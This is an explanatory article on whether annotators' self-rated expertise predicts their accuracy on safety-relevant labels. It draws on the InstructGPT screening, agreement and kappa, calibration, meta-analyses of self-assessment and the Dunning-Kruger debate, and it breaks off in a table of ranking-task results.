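# Can annotators' self-reported expertise predict their accuracy on safety-relevant labeling?

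## What does it mean for a safety label to be accurate?

Data annotators attach labels or ratings to text, images or an AI model's answers, so that developers can use the results to train or test a system. When the material bears on safety, such as an ethnic insult or advice about a drug, developers want annotators who know the subject, and the cheapest way to find them is to ask. Anything annotators say about themselves in reply, from "I'm a nurse" to "I'm fairly sure about this one", is a self-report. Experiments can test how well self-reports predict accurate labeling, but the experimenter has to score the labels against some standard, and for safety labels that standard is harder to choose than it looks.

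### The InstructGPT screening

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI used about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. Some of the material was sensitive, and the researchers wanted annotators who would notice harmful outputs and who were alert to the preferences of different demographic groups. They screened candidates in four ways:

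- Candidates flagged sensitive text in a set that the researchers had already labeled. "Sensitive" covered anything that could arouse strong negative feelings, including toxic, sexual, violent and political material.
- Candidates ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own.
- Candidates wrote answers to a few delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
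- Candidates answered a question: "For what topics or cultural groups are you comfortable identifying sensitive speech?"

The researchers applied soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on the flagging and ranking tests and 6 out of 7 on the writing test, but set no cutoff for the question about comfort with identifying sensitive content. OpenAI wanted a team that could collectively recognize such content in many areas. The researchers said they could not hire contractors by demographic criteria for legal reasons, so they asked about comfort instead. Ouyang and colleagues did not report whether candidates who named a group later labeled content about that group better than candidates who did not, so the question's validity is unknown. Its wording is also ambiguous, since a person might be "comfortable" because they know the slang, belong to the group, or aren't much bothered by ugly text.

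The researchers used annotators' work both to train InstructGPT and to evaluate it. Annotators wrote example answers that the model learned from directly, and they ranked model answers for about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer an annotator would prefer, and then trained InstructGPT to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators also judged the finished model's answers, marking, for instance, whether an answer denigrated a protected class or gave harmful advice. If annotators consistently let one kind of harm pass, that harm gets into the training signal and the evaluation also misses it.

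Developers have other uses for safety labels, such as training guardrail models that check a chatbot's output before a user sees it. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers also give much of the labeling to language models.

What counts as safety-relevant varies between developers. *AILuminate* (2025), which introduced a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, sorts hazards into physical, nonphysical and contextual ones. Physical hazards include answers that endorse or enable bodily harm. Contextual hazards, which are sexual content and specialized advice such as health advice, are harmful only in some settings. The categories apply to the content of an answer, not the risk that somebody comes to harm, so annotators don't have to predict what a reader will do with it.

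### What annotators can report about themselves

OpenAI's question is one of several that a developer might ask annotators, and what makes an answer true depends on the question.

| Self-report | Example | When annotators give it |
|---|---|---|
| General skill | "I'm good at spotting hate speech" | Once |
| Topic familiarity | "I know how people talk on gaming forums" | Once per topic |
| Credential | "I'm a registered pharmacist" | Once |
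| Group membership | "I'm Muslim" | Once |
| Item confidence | "I'm 80% sure of this label" | With each label |
| Declining an item | "I'd rather skip this one" | On items they choose |

A credential or group membership is a fact about an annotator's life, and a developer may learn little about labeling from it even when it is true, since a real pharmacist can misread the instructions. A statement of general skill is a direct claim about labeling ability, but no document can confirm it. Confidence in a single item is narrower, and a developer who has the right answers can check it label by label. Declining an item amounts to reporting very low confidence, though annotators also skip items because they are tired or upset.

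### Fact, policy and the people affected

To score an annotator, a developer needs reference labels, the labels treated as correct. These usually exist for only a small share of the material. Developers often mix these "gold items" in with the ordinary work and count how often each annotator's label matches the reference. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) pointed out that the share stays small because nobody would need annotation if the truth were available for every item. They also noted that reference labels, often produced by experts, are stand-ins for a truth that may be unknown or disputed. Some researchers they interviewed warned that checks using gold items that don't represent the wider material will miss the same problems every time.

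There are three standards from which a reference label can come.

For some safety labels, being accurate means matching a fact. Suppose a chatbot tells an adult to take 10 grams of paracetamol a day, when the usual maximum is 4 grams. Whether that dose is dangerous does not depend on what annotators, the developer or users think or want. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, described annotators in this situation as sources of evidence and concluded that developers should pick them for their knowledge of the domain.

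When annotators judge whether a text breaks a written policy, such as rule 4 of a platform's content rules, the correct label is the one that a careful application of the rule yields. Annotators who think the rule is foolish are still supposed to apply it. Coyne calls this role "extension": annotators extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, and the designers may overrule them freely. The correct label for the same text can therefore differ from one policy to another. In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI tested models that read a policy and classify content under it. OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted a model as accurate on a text only if it matched the reference label under every policy. The larger of the two released models did so for 46.3% of the texts.

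On one view, a safety label is accurate if it matches the judgment of the people affected, so disabled people should decide whether a remark demeans disabled people. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) argued for this standard because members of the targeted group bear the harm and probably have the most relevant experience of it. In their dataset, five annotators rated each text for offensiveness from 0 to 4. If only one or two of the five belong to the targeted group, the others can outvote them, and the majority label can then be wrong by this standard.

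Their two grounds have different consequences for self-reports. If group members know more, then in-group annotators (those who say they belong to the targeted group) should come closer to some independent standard, which an experiment can test. If group members have the right to decide, there is no independent standard, and membership is a qualification by definition. Coyne makes the same distinction between evidence and what he calls authority. A more workable version, between these two, takes the group's average rating as the reference label. An individual member can miss that average, so a member's label can still be accurate or inaccurate.

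Whether a label is accurate can depend on the standard used to judge it. Suppose someone writes under a news story that gay people are mentally ill, and an annotator marks the comment as unacceptable. That label is wrong under Meta's *Hateful Conduct* rules as of March 2026, which forbid insults that allege mental illness but make an exception for allegations based on gender or sexual orientation. The label is very probably right if gay readers are the judges. It is also right if the task is to flag false medical claims, because psychiatrists do not class homosexuality as an illness.

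Suppose this annotator is a gay man who told the developer that he recognizes anti-gay abuse when he sees it. His self-report would look misleading if the gold labels followed Meta's rules, but very accurate if other gay annotators had supplied them. So a finding that self-rated expertise does or doesn't predict accuracy is incomplete unless the researcher also reports which standard the labels were judged against.

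The InstructGPT screening had this problem. Ouyang and colleagues stated that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. Their flagging and ranking tests fit that aim because they measured agreement with the researchers, but the question about cultural groups fits it less well. Coyne calls this a minor case of "self-defeat", in which parts of a procedure work against each other. A candidate who knew a community well and flagged a slur that the researchers had missed would have lost points on the flagging test for using the knowledge that the question was meant to find.

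Coyne allows that designers may simply want their system to reflect what a community thinks, in which case it makes sense to choose annotators who know that community. Coyne does not apply this defense to InstructGPT, but Ouyang and colleagues said they wanted annotators who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups, which is a similar aim. On this more charitable reading, the self-report question is defensible, and the weak point is the reference labels, which the researchers wrote themselves.

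Even when the standard is settled, a mismatch with the reference label is not always the annotator's doing. Harvey and colleagues list five sources of trouble:

- error, where the annotator did not follow the instructions;
- ambiguity, where the instructions do not determine the label;
- impossibility, where the item does not contain enough information;
- subjectivity, where the label depends on personal values;
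- identity, where the annotator is the wrong kind of person for the task, as when an AI system fills in a survey of human preferences.

Oesterling and colleagues point out that a ban on "offensive language" is ambiguous because it leaves open whether a teacher may quote such language. They also describe datasets that give a single safety label to each pair of user request and model answer. An annotator who reads a vile request followed by a polite refusal may mark the pair as unsafe when the task was to judge the refusal. Expertise in hate speech does not prevent that mistake, and it may not help with the ambiguous ban either, so accuracy scores partly reflect factors that self-reported knowledge cannot predict.

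### Why agreement is not accuracy

Reference labels are expensive, so many annotation teams instead measure inter-annotator agreement, or how often annotators give the same label. This can be done without knowing the right answer, but it doesn't show whether the labels are correct. Five annotators who all assume that an over-the-counter painkiller must be harmless will all pass the 10-gram paracetamol answer. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) points out that a team can agree perfectly while sharing the same misconception. Low agreement, meanwhile, may reflect real ambiguity in the material rather than careless work, according to *Counting on Consensus* (2026).

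Agreement among annotators is weak evidence that their labels are accurate. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's screened annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a separate group hired from the same vendors without screening agreed 77.3% of the time. The unscreened group may simply have been more alike, so the gap doesn't mean that screening selected less accurate annotators.

Raw percentages have a further defect, because annotators often agree by luck. If nearly all posts are harmless, two people who label without reading will mostly match. Researchers therefore correct for chance with measures such as kappa, which is

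κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) reports a small experiment that used both measures. Three randomly assigned groups of 20 annotators labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful. They agreed 73.9% of the time, but kappa was only 0.20, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement. The second group received detailed guidelines and agreed 93.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78. The third group received only a short definition of hate speech and did no better than the first, with 72.5% agreement and a kappa of 0.15.

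Detailed guidelines can get annotators to apply the same standard, which a brief definition apparently can't do. When researchers score annotators against a policy after showing them two sentences of it, what looks like a lack of skill may be each annotator applying a private standard. But the 93.7% doesn't establish that the second group was right, even about the policy, and it has no bearing on whether the people targeted in those posts would have accepted the labels.

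### Validity, calibration and discrimination

Once there are reference labels, three quantities describe how good a self-report is.

The validity of a self-report is its correlation, r, with measured accuracy across annotators, which ranges from −1 to 1. At 0, self-reports give no information about who is accurate, and at 1 they rank annotators exactly by accuracy. Values in between are easy to overrate. If r is 0.3 and both quantities follow a bell curve, an annotator whose self-rating is above the median has about a 60% chance of also being above the median in accuracy, compared with 50% for an annotator picked at random.

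Noise in annotators' accuracy scores pulls the observed correlation between self-reported expertise and accuracy toward zero. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5, but the researcher tests each annotator on so few gold items that scores from two such tests would correlate at only 0.5. The researcher will then observe a correlation of about 0.35, so a low observed correlation can be partly due to a short test.

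Confidence ratings on individual items can be assessed for calibration and discrimination. Confidence is well calibrated if it matches the share of labels that are right. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) gives the example that answers given with 75% confidence should be correct 75% of the time. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

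People can be poorly calibrated and still be decent at discrimination. Fleming and Lau (2014) illustrate this with an extreme case in *How to measure metacognition*. For a milder case, suppose an annotator labels 100 comments. She is "95% sure" of 50 labels, and 40 of those are right. She is "75% sure" of the other 50, and 20 of those are right. Her average confidence is 85% and her accuracy is 60%, so she is badly overconfident, and this is true at both confidence levels. Yet her confidence is informative, because 30 of her 40 mistakes are among the comments she was less sure about. The discrimination measure is about 0.71. A developer who ignored the exact percentages and sent the less confident half to a second annotator would recheck most of her errors.

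A one-off rating of general skill can't be broken down this way. Fleming and Lau consider someone who rates their own memory on a scale from 1 to 10 and then does badly on memory tests. The gap could come from reluctance to give themselves a low mark or from a real inability to judge their own performance, and we can't tell which from a single number. Calibration in the strict sense also doesn't apply to a rating like "4 out of 5 at spotting hate speech", because there is no specific accuracy it should match.

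Validity is the useful measure for self-ratings of general skill because it compares annotators with each other, while discrimination compares one annotator's own answers. Every annotator in a pool could know which of their labels are unreliable, yet their self-ratings of general skill could still be useless for ranking them, because a modest expert and an overconfident beginner may both rate themselves a 4.

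## How closely do people's ratings of their own skill match their measured skill?

Psychologists have compared people's ratings of their own skill with their measured performance for more than a century. Most participants were students, employees or athletes, and far fewer studies have tested annotators. But these studies usually report the correlation between self-rating and performance, which a developer would want to know before ranking candidates by self-reported skill.

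Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, combined much of this work by collecting meta-analyses, which average the results of many earlier studies. They included a meta-analysis if its participants were older than 13 on average and had judged their own ability in some domain, for instance by rating their skill, their knowledge or their confidence of doing well. It also had to include an outside measure of that ability, such as a test score, a grade or a supervisor's evaluation, and report an overall correlation between the two. They included 22 meta-analyses and rejected 49 others, some because they dealt with personality or attitudes rather than ability.

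Zell and Krizan then took a plain average of the 22 correlations, so a meta-analysis covering 1,122 people counted as much as one covering 125,308. The average was 0.29, with a standard deviation of 0.11. All 22 were positive, and 21 lay between 0.09 and 0.39. They called this moderate insight. An earlier review, *Flawed Self-Assessment* (Dunning, Heath and Suls, 2004), described the correlations in many domains less favorably, as "moderate to meager".

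### What a correlation of 0.29 is worth

Suppose a developer picks two candidates at random and hires the one with the higher self-rating. How often is that the more skilled of the two? If self-ratings and skill are jointly normally distributed, the probability is

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

with the arcsine in radians. To see where this comes from, take the difference between the two candidates' self-ratings and the difference between their skills. These two differences are also jointly normal, they average zero, and they have the same correlation r as the original scores. The developer chooses correctly when both differences have the same sign. For a pair of normal variables centered on zero, the chance that both are positive is 1/4 + arcsin(r)/2π, and the chance that both are negative is the same, so the total is the formula above.

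The psychologist William Dunlap proposed this conversion in 1994, and Wuensch (2015), in *CL*, illustrates it with Karl Pearson's data on the heights of fathers and sons. Those heights correlate at 0.40, so the taller of two fathers has the taller son 63% of the time. Self-ratings and measured skill typically correlate at 0.29, so the person with the higher self-rating is the more skilled of two people 59% of the time. A self-rating therefore typically predicts a person's skill less well than a father's height predicts his son's height.

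Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019), in *Common language effect size for correlations*, pointed out that this number is also the chance that someone above average on one variable is above average on the other. They extended the idea to other cutoffs, which is useful when a developer wants only the best candidates. If r is 0.29, about 33% of the people in the top fifth by self-rating are also in the top fifth by skill, compared with 20% of people chosen at random. But about 34% of the top self-raters are below the median in skill.

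The table gives Zell and Krizan's correlations by domain, along with the chance that, in a random pair of people, the one with the higher self-rating is more skilled.

| What people rated | Meta-analyses | Mean r | Higher self-rater is more skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language competence | 1 | 0.63 | 72% |
| Academic ability | 7 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Intellectual ability | 1 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Sports ability | 2 | 0.31 | 60% |
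| Perceived knowledge | 1 | 0.27 | 59% |
| Vocational skills | 6 | 0.26 | 58% |
| Medical skills | 1 | 0.22 | 57% |
| Memory ability | 1 | 0.15 | 55% |
| Nonverbal skills | 1 | 0.09 | 53% |
| All 22, including one with mixed domains | 22 | 0.29 | 59% |

These percentages slightly overstate how useful self-ratings are for the kind of question developers ask. The formula assumes that no two people give the same rating, but on a five-point scale many pairs tie, and the developer has to choose between them some other way.

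Unlike the other domains, "perceived knowledge" spans subjects. It covers people's answers to questions such as "How knowledgeable are you about math?" It is the closest match in the table to self-rated expertise, and its correlation of 0.27 is about average. The medical figure comes from medical students; practicing physicians have been studied separately. Nonverbal skills include telling from someone's face and gestures whether they are lying, and people's self-ratings barely predict their measured skill in this domain.

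### Later meta-analyses

The figure for language competence looks too high. It comes from a 1998 meta-analysis with 2,492 participants. Li and Zhang (2021), in *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment*, pooled 67 studies with more than 68,500 participants and found a correlation of 0.47. Goetze and Driver found a correlation of 0.46 when they pooled studies comparing language learners' belief in their own ability with their achievement. At 0.47, the person who rates themselves higher of two people is the more skilled one about 65% of the time, which is still better than in any other domain in the table.

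Newer work on intelligence has changed the estimate very little. Patzl's (2021) master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *You (don't) know best what you can do*, updated an older meta-analysis to cover 98 studies and found a correlation of 0.31 between people's estimates of their own intelligence and their scores on standardized tests. Its published successor, *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2024), covers a somewhat different set of 93 studies, with 36,833 participants, and reports a correlation of 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.33). It also reran the analysis in 4,980 ways, for example with only student samples or only tests of verbal ability. The correlation was positive and statistically significant in 96% of these versions, and the average was 0.32. There were some signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished, but not enough to change the average much.

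*How Accurate Are Our Students?* (León, Panadero and García-Martínez, 2023) reviewed 160 articles that compared students' scores for their own work with an expert's, usually a teacher's. The average relationship was equivalent to a correlation of about 0.44. However, the students were judging a specific piece of work they had just done, while a candidate annotator who claims to be good at spotting hate speech is judging a general skill.

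### Which questions and tasks give a closer match

Zell and Krizan compared conditions within and between the meta-analyses to see when self-ratings work better. Their clearest result was that specific self-ratings match measured skill better than global ones. In the seven meta-analyses with separate figures for each, the average correlation was 0.28 for specific ratings and 0.18 for global ones. A developer should therefore expect answers to "How well do you know the slang used on gaming forums?" to predict accuracy better than answers to "How good are you at content moderation?" The gain is modest, however. Someone using self-ratings to pick the better of two candidates would be right 59% of the time with specific ratings and 56% with global ones.

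The other comparisons rest on fewer meta-analyses, and some are unreliable. For example, a single meta-analysis accounts for the apparent advantage of tasks with clear right answers. Four meta-analyses used only objective measures of performance, such as the number of correct answers, and their correlations averaged 0.30. Four others used only subjective measures, such as supervisors' evaluations, and averaged 0.22. But the objective group includes the old meta-analysis on language, with its correlation of 0.63. The other three average about 0.19, which is lower than the subjective group.

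The average correlation between self-rated and measured skill was 0.32 for simple tasks, 0.21 for moderately complex ones and 0.20 for complex ones, but these averages come from only two meta-analyses. For simple tasks, one found a correlation of 0.53 and the other 0.10. The 0.10 is lower than anything either found for harder tasks, so in that meta-analysis the correlation was weakest for simple tasks. Familiarity with the task made a small difference (0.32 versus 0.26), also based on two meta-analyses.

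People rate their own skill only slightly more accurately after a test than before it, even though the test gives them fresh evidence. In the four meta-analyses that allowed the comparison, the correlations between self-rated and measured skill were 0.29 after and 0.27 before. Zell and Krizan suggested that people's existing opinions of their ability affect how hard a test seems, so those with low opinions find it harder than those with high opinions, even when they score the same. If that is right, developers can't make self-ratings accurate just by letting candidates try the work first.

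Asking people to compare themselves with others is another possible improvement. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, self-ratings that used labels such as "above average" correlated more strongly with measured skill than self-ratings without a comparison. This difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the type of ability and the type of participant.

Zell and Krizan acknowledged that they didn't test whether any of these differences were statistically significant, because the meta-analyses had used different statistical models and their margins of error were not comparable. They also noted that at least ten of the 22 meta-analyses shared some studies, so the 22 are not independent evidence. The overall figure of about 0.3 is much better supported than the explanations of what raises or lowers it.

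### Why the match is loose

People need feedback to learn how good they are, and in many areas they get little. Language learners find out quickly when nobody understands them, but someone who decides that a stranger is lying rarely learns whether it was true, and so can stay mistaken about how well they detect lies. The results for intelligence fit this explanation, since people estimated their numerical ability more accurately than any other kind. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* suggests that everyday life corrects people's arithmetic, for example when they split a restaurant bill. Praise can mislead people, because they tend to accept it as information about their ability when the other person was only being kind.

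Annotators probably get relatively poor feedback on their accuracy. Reference labels are scarce, so annotators seldom learn which of their routine labels were wrong. People who aren't annotators but say they can recognize toxic comments have usually never had their judgment checked.

Vague terms are a second cause. People rating their own athleticism can give more weight to the sports they are good at, so everyone can be right by their own definition. "Good at spotting harmful content" is similarly vague. One candidate may be thinking of racial slurs and another of dangerous medical advice, in which case their ratings don't measure the same skill.

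People also want to think well of themselves. *Unskilled and Don't Want to Be Aware of It* (Kim, Chiu and Bregant, 2015) tested whether this affects self-ratings, using a task involving visual puns. After participants had finished the task, but before they estimated their performance, the researchers varied how relevant the task seemed to people of their sex. Poor performers overestimated themselves less when the task seemed to have little to do with them. Because the manipulation came after the task, it must have changed their estimates rather than their performance. Candidates for paid annotation also want the work, which gives them a reason to rate themselves highly that most participants in this research did not have.

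Part of the looseness comes from the measurements and not from the people. Noise in self-ratings pulls the observed correlation toward zero, just as noise in accuracy scores does. The size of this effect, called attenuation, depends on the reliability of each measure, which is the correlation one would get between two equivalent versions of it:

r(observed) = r(true) × √(reliability of the self-rating × reliability of the skill measure).

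Measurement error lowers the observed correlation between self-rated and tested skill. If the self-rating has a reliability of 0.7 and the skill test 0.8, a true correlation of 0.39 will show up as about 0.29. Researchers correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Patzl's correction for intelligence raised the correlation from 0.31 to 0.39. Ten of the meta-analyses in Zell and Krizan's synthesis reported both uncorrected and corrected correlations, which averaged 0.27 and 0.35 respectively.

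Corrected figures are somewhat shaky because studies often don't report reliabilities, so researchers have to estimate them. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* had to estimate 178 for self-ratings and 131 for intelligence tests. Patzl also quotes the psychologist Robert Rosenthal's old objection to correcting figures at all, which is that a meta-analysis should teach us "what is", not what we might find if we could measure everything perfectly.

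When a developer is choosing annotators, it makes sense to correct the correlation for noise in the skill test but not for noise in the self-ratings. The developer wants to know candidates' real skill but has only their actual, noisy self-ratings to go on. In the example above, that means dividing 0.29 by √0.8 alone, which gives 0.32 rather than 0.39. Self-ratings are a weak guide to skill with either figure, since even a correlation of 0.39 would identify the better of two people only 63% of the time.

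Selected samples weaken correlations too. If everybody in a group has roughly the same skill, there is little for self-ratings to pick up, and what differences remain between the ratings are mostly noise. Statisticians call this range restriction. When a group has already been selected on skill, the correlation within it is approximately

r(selected) = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²),

where u is the standard deviation of skill in the selected group divided by the standard deviation in the full population. Suppose a developer has screened annotators with a test, and the spread of skill among those who passed is half what it was among all applicants. A correlation of 0.29 among the applicants falls to about 0.15 among the annotators, and the higher self-rater in a pair is then the better one only 55% of the time. Self-ratings are therefore least useful for fine distinctions within a team that has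 already passed a test.

The formula assumes that selection changes only the spread, which may not be true. Patzl expected students to show a lower correlation than the general public because they are a more uniform group. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* reports a higher correlation for students, and suggests this is because they have taken many tests and seen the results. For the same reason, the self-ratings of annotators who regularly see their scores might match their measured skill more closely than the formula predicts.

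### The Dunning-Kruger dispute

The best-known claim about self-assessment is that the least competent people are the worst at it. In the 1990s, the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning gave students a test of logical reasoning and asked them how they had done compared with others. The bottom quarter scored around the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 68th. The top quarter placed themselves too low, though by a smaller margin. Kruger and Dunning's explanation, which McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) call the "dual-burden" account in *Skill and self-knowledge*, is that judging whether you have done a task well takes the same knowledge as doing it. For example, someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar will write bad sentences and be unable to see that they are bad.

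Critics replied that the pattern would appear even if everyone had equally poor insight. Suppose people have no idea how they did, and all guess the 65th percentile because most people believe they are a bit better than average. The bottom quarter, which averages about the 12th percentile, would overestimate itself by more than 50 points, and the top quarter, which averages about the 88th, would underestimate itself by more than 20. This is close to what Kruger and Dunning found. In a replication, Krueger and Mueller (2002, *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*) found that the errors of high and low performers were no longer lopsided when they statistically removed either the general overrating or the regression to the mean.

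Researchers typically use the same test score twice, first to sort people into good and bad performers and then to subtract it from their self-estimates to see who overestimated. The British Psychological Society's *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* calls this "double dipping". It makes the results vulnerable to regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by less extreme ones. Some people land in the bottom group because they had a bad day. Their self-estimates reflect their usual ability, so they look inflated next to an unusually low score.

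*Blocked Presentation Leads Participants to Overutilize Domain Familiarity as a Cue* (2023) describes the statistical explanations of the effect as "repeatedly debunked as exhaustive explanations." Few people deny that regression and general overrating contribute to the effect, but they disagree about whether a lack of insight also explains part of it.

Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect*, built a mathematical model that could represent both explanations. It treats a person as a statistician who estimates their own ability. Before the test, the person has some belief about how good they are, represented by a normal distribution. During the test, they form an impression of whether they got each question right. Afterwards, they combine the two by Bayes' rule. In the model, the probability that a person believes they answered a question correctly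 is

(1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p), where p = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^−(θ−β)).

Here θ is the person's ability, β is the difficulty of the question and g is the chance of guessing correctly, which is 0.2 with five options. The important quantity is ε, the probability that the person is mistaken about whether their answer was right. It is 0 if they always know and 0.5 if their judgment is no better than chance.

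Poor performers overestimate themselves in this model even when ε is 0. A short test is limited evidence, so a sensible person stays fairly close to their prior estimate, which for a poor performer is usually too high. If people start out more optimistic, all the estimates go up. If ε goes up, the estimates of good and poor performers move closer together. So the model can produce something like the Dunning-Kruger pattern without assuming that poor performers are any worse at spotting their mistakes.

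Jansen and colleagues then compared two versions. In the first, ε is the same for everybody. In the second, which represents the dual-burden account, ε falls as a person's score rises. The two versions' predictions differ mainly for very high and very low scorers. Older studies could not tell the versions apart because they had too few participants and usually plotted only four group averages. Jansen and colleagues therefore recruited about 3,500 people for each of two tests on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. One test covered grammar and the other logical reasoning. Each had 20 questions, taken as far as possible from Kruger and Dunning's original tests.

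The second version fitted better on both tests, even after a penalty for its extra parameter. In grammar, the estimated chance of misjudging whether one's own answer was right fell from 45% for someone with no correct answers to 35% for someone with a perfect score. In logical reasoning, it fell from 50% to 35%. Poor performers therefore seem less able to tell when they are wrong, as Kruger and Dunning argued.

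The improvement was small, however. Letting ε depend on the score reduced the model's squared error by about 1% in grammar and 1.6% in logical reasoning. With thousands of participants, this difference is statistically very clear, but it explains little about why any one person misjudges themselves. Most of the variation in people's estimates was between people with the same score. Jansen and colleagues' figures imply that actual scores accounted for only about 9% of the variation in estimates for grammar and about 5% for logical reasoning. Those shares correspond to correlations of roughly 0.29 and 0.23, very near Zell and Krizan's average. The participants did small online jobs for money, as many annotators do.

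McIntosh and colleagues concluded that their results refuted the dual-burden account, which holds that unskilled people overestimate themselves because they also lack the insight to recognize their poor performance. They measured the skill of 151 students and graduates with 48 visual puzzles, then measured their self-assessment on 90 different puzzles, so that the same scores weren't used for both. The less skilled people still overestimated themselves more, so regression to the mean in the test scores can't be the entire explanation. Participants also rated how sure they were of each of the 90 answers. Poor performers were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but no worse than their low performance would predict, and they were less confident than good performers. The researchers estimated that actual performance produced the overestimation and that differences in insight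 slightly reduced it.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since both found that people who perform poorly are worse at judging which of their answers were right. Jansen and colleagues count this as support for Kruger and Dunning. McIntosh and colleagues argue that it simply follows from knowing less about the task and doesn't cause the overestimation. Jansen and colleagues' own figures show that including it improves the fit only slightly, so McIntosh and colleagues seem more likely to be right about the main cause. In their account, nearly everyone gives a noisy and rather optimistic guess, which is furthest off for people who perform poorly. The effect may not be universal. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* (2024) reports little evidence of it in people's ratings of their own creativity.

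### Ranking people and estimating their level

Self-ratings rank candidates poorly when good and bad performers give similar ratings. *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness*, which summarizes the original experiments on the Dunning-Kruger effect, reports that the self-ratings of competent and incompetent participants hardly differed. This would be just as damaging if both groups had been modest. Popular accounts of the effect suggest that self-ratings are useless because incompetent people overrate themselves, but overrating does not in itself harm a ranking. If every candidate added 20 points to their true percentile, the order would be unchanged and self-ratings would still correlate perfectly with true percentiles.

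The two explanations of the effect have slightly different consequences for ranking. If everyone's guess is equally noisy, self-ratings are about equally weak at all levels of skill, but if poor performers are also less able to notice their mistakes, self-ratings work worst among the weakest candidates. In Jansen and colleagues' model for logical reasoning, people at the very bottom can't tell which of their answers were right, so their ratings don't distinguish bad performers from even worse ones. A developer who uses self-ratings mainly to keep out the worst annotators would then be using them where they are least reliable. The difference in people's ability to notice mistakes had only a small effect, though, so the general noise in self-ratings is the bigger problem.

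Overrating distorts a ranking when some groups do it more than others. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* cites research in which women's estimates of their own IQ were more than six points below their test scores. The paper found no sign that the correlation between self-estimates and measured scores differs by sex. But if a developer ranks men and women together by self-rating, a woman will rank below an equally skilled man.

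Estimating people's skill levels is a separate task from ranking them. General overrating matters a great deal if a developer accepts everyone who claims to be "at least 80% accurate" or who rates themselves 4 out of 5. In León and colleagues' review, students' grades for their own work tracked their teachers' grades fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.44, but were on average too generous by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The teachers could have used those self-assessments to rank students roughly, but not as grades.

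A developer who has measured the skill of a sample of annotators could use the results to convert self-ratings into more realistic estimates. If the correlation (r) between self-rating and skill is 0.29, a person who rates themselves one standard deviation above average would be expected to be 0.29 standard deviations above average in skill. That puts them at about the 61st percentile in skill, although 84% of candidates rated themselves lower. The conversion removes the overoptimism on average, but it keeps the candidates in the same order, so it doesn't make self-ratings more useful for choosing among them.

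Any correction for how much people overrate themselves has to be measured again for each kind of task. Jansen and colleagues' participants overestimated their grammar scores by 2.3 points out of 20 and their logic scores by only 1.4. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) found that overestimation can even turn into underestimation. People tend to overestimate their scores on hard tasks while believing they did worse than others, and to underestimate their scores on easy tasks while believing they did better. So a developer who has measured how much annotators overrate themselves at labeling obvious spam can't subtract the same amount when the annotators label coded insults. The correction may even go in the wrong direction if the developer asked annotators about their score on one task and their rank on the other.

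## Do self-ratings pick out the best judges when judges are tested?

Zell and Krizan's average correlation of 0.29 covers abilities as different as sport and schoolwork. An annotator has the narrower job of looking at something and giving a judgment that turns out right or wrong. Several research teams have asked people how much they knew about a subject, then scored their judgments in that subject. Most of these people were students, forecasters or scientists, and only a few were annotators. Their self-ratings were usually weakly related or unrelated to their accuracy, but there are exceptions.

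### Students putting lists in order

Lee, Steyvers and colleagues (2012), in *Inferring Expertise in Knowledge and Prediction Ranking Tasks*, gave 70 students at the University of California, Irvine, eight lists to put in order. Six were ten-item lists testing general knowledge, such as American holidays by date or countries by land area. For the other two, students predicted the final standings of the 32 National Football League teams and the order in which 20 contestants would leave the television show *Survivor*. Beforehand, the students rated their knowledge of each topic from 1 (no knowledge) to 5 (expert). The researchers counted the pairs of items that each student put in the wrong order. For a ten-item list, the count could range from 0 for a perfect ranking to 45 for a completely reversed one.

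The table shows how strongly two measures of expertise correlated with accuracy. A positive number means students with more expertise by that measure made fewer errors.

| List | Self-rating beforehand | Model-based estimate |
|---|---|---|
| American holidays | 0.24 | 0.92 |
| Countries by land area | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| Constitutional amendments | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| US cities by population | 0.16 | 0.78 |
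| US presidents | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| World cities by population | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| NFL teams | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| *Survivor* contestants | not usable | 0.40 |

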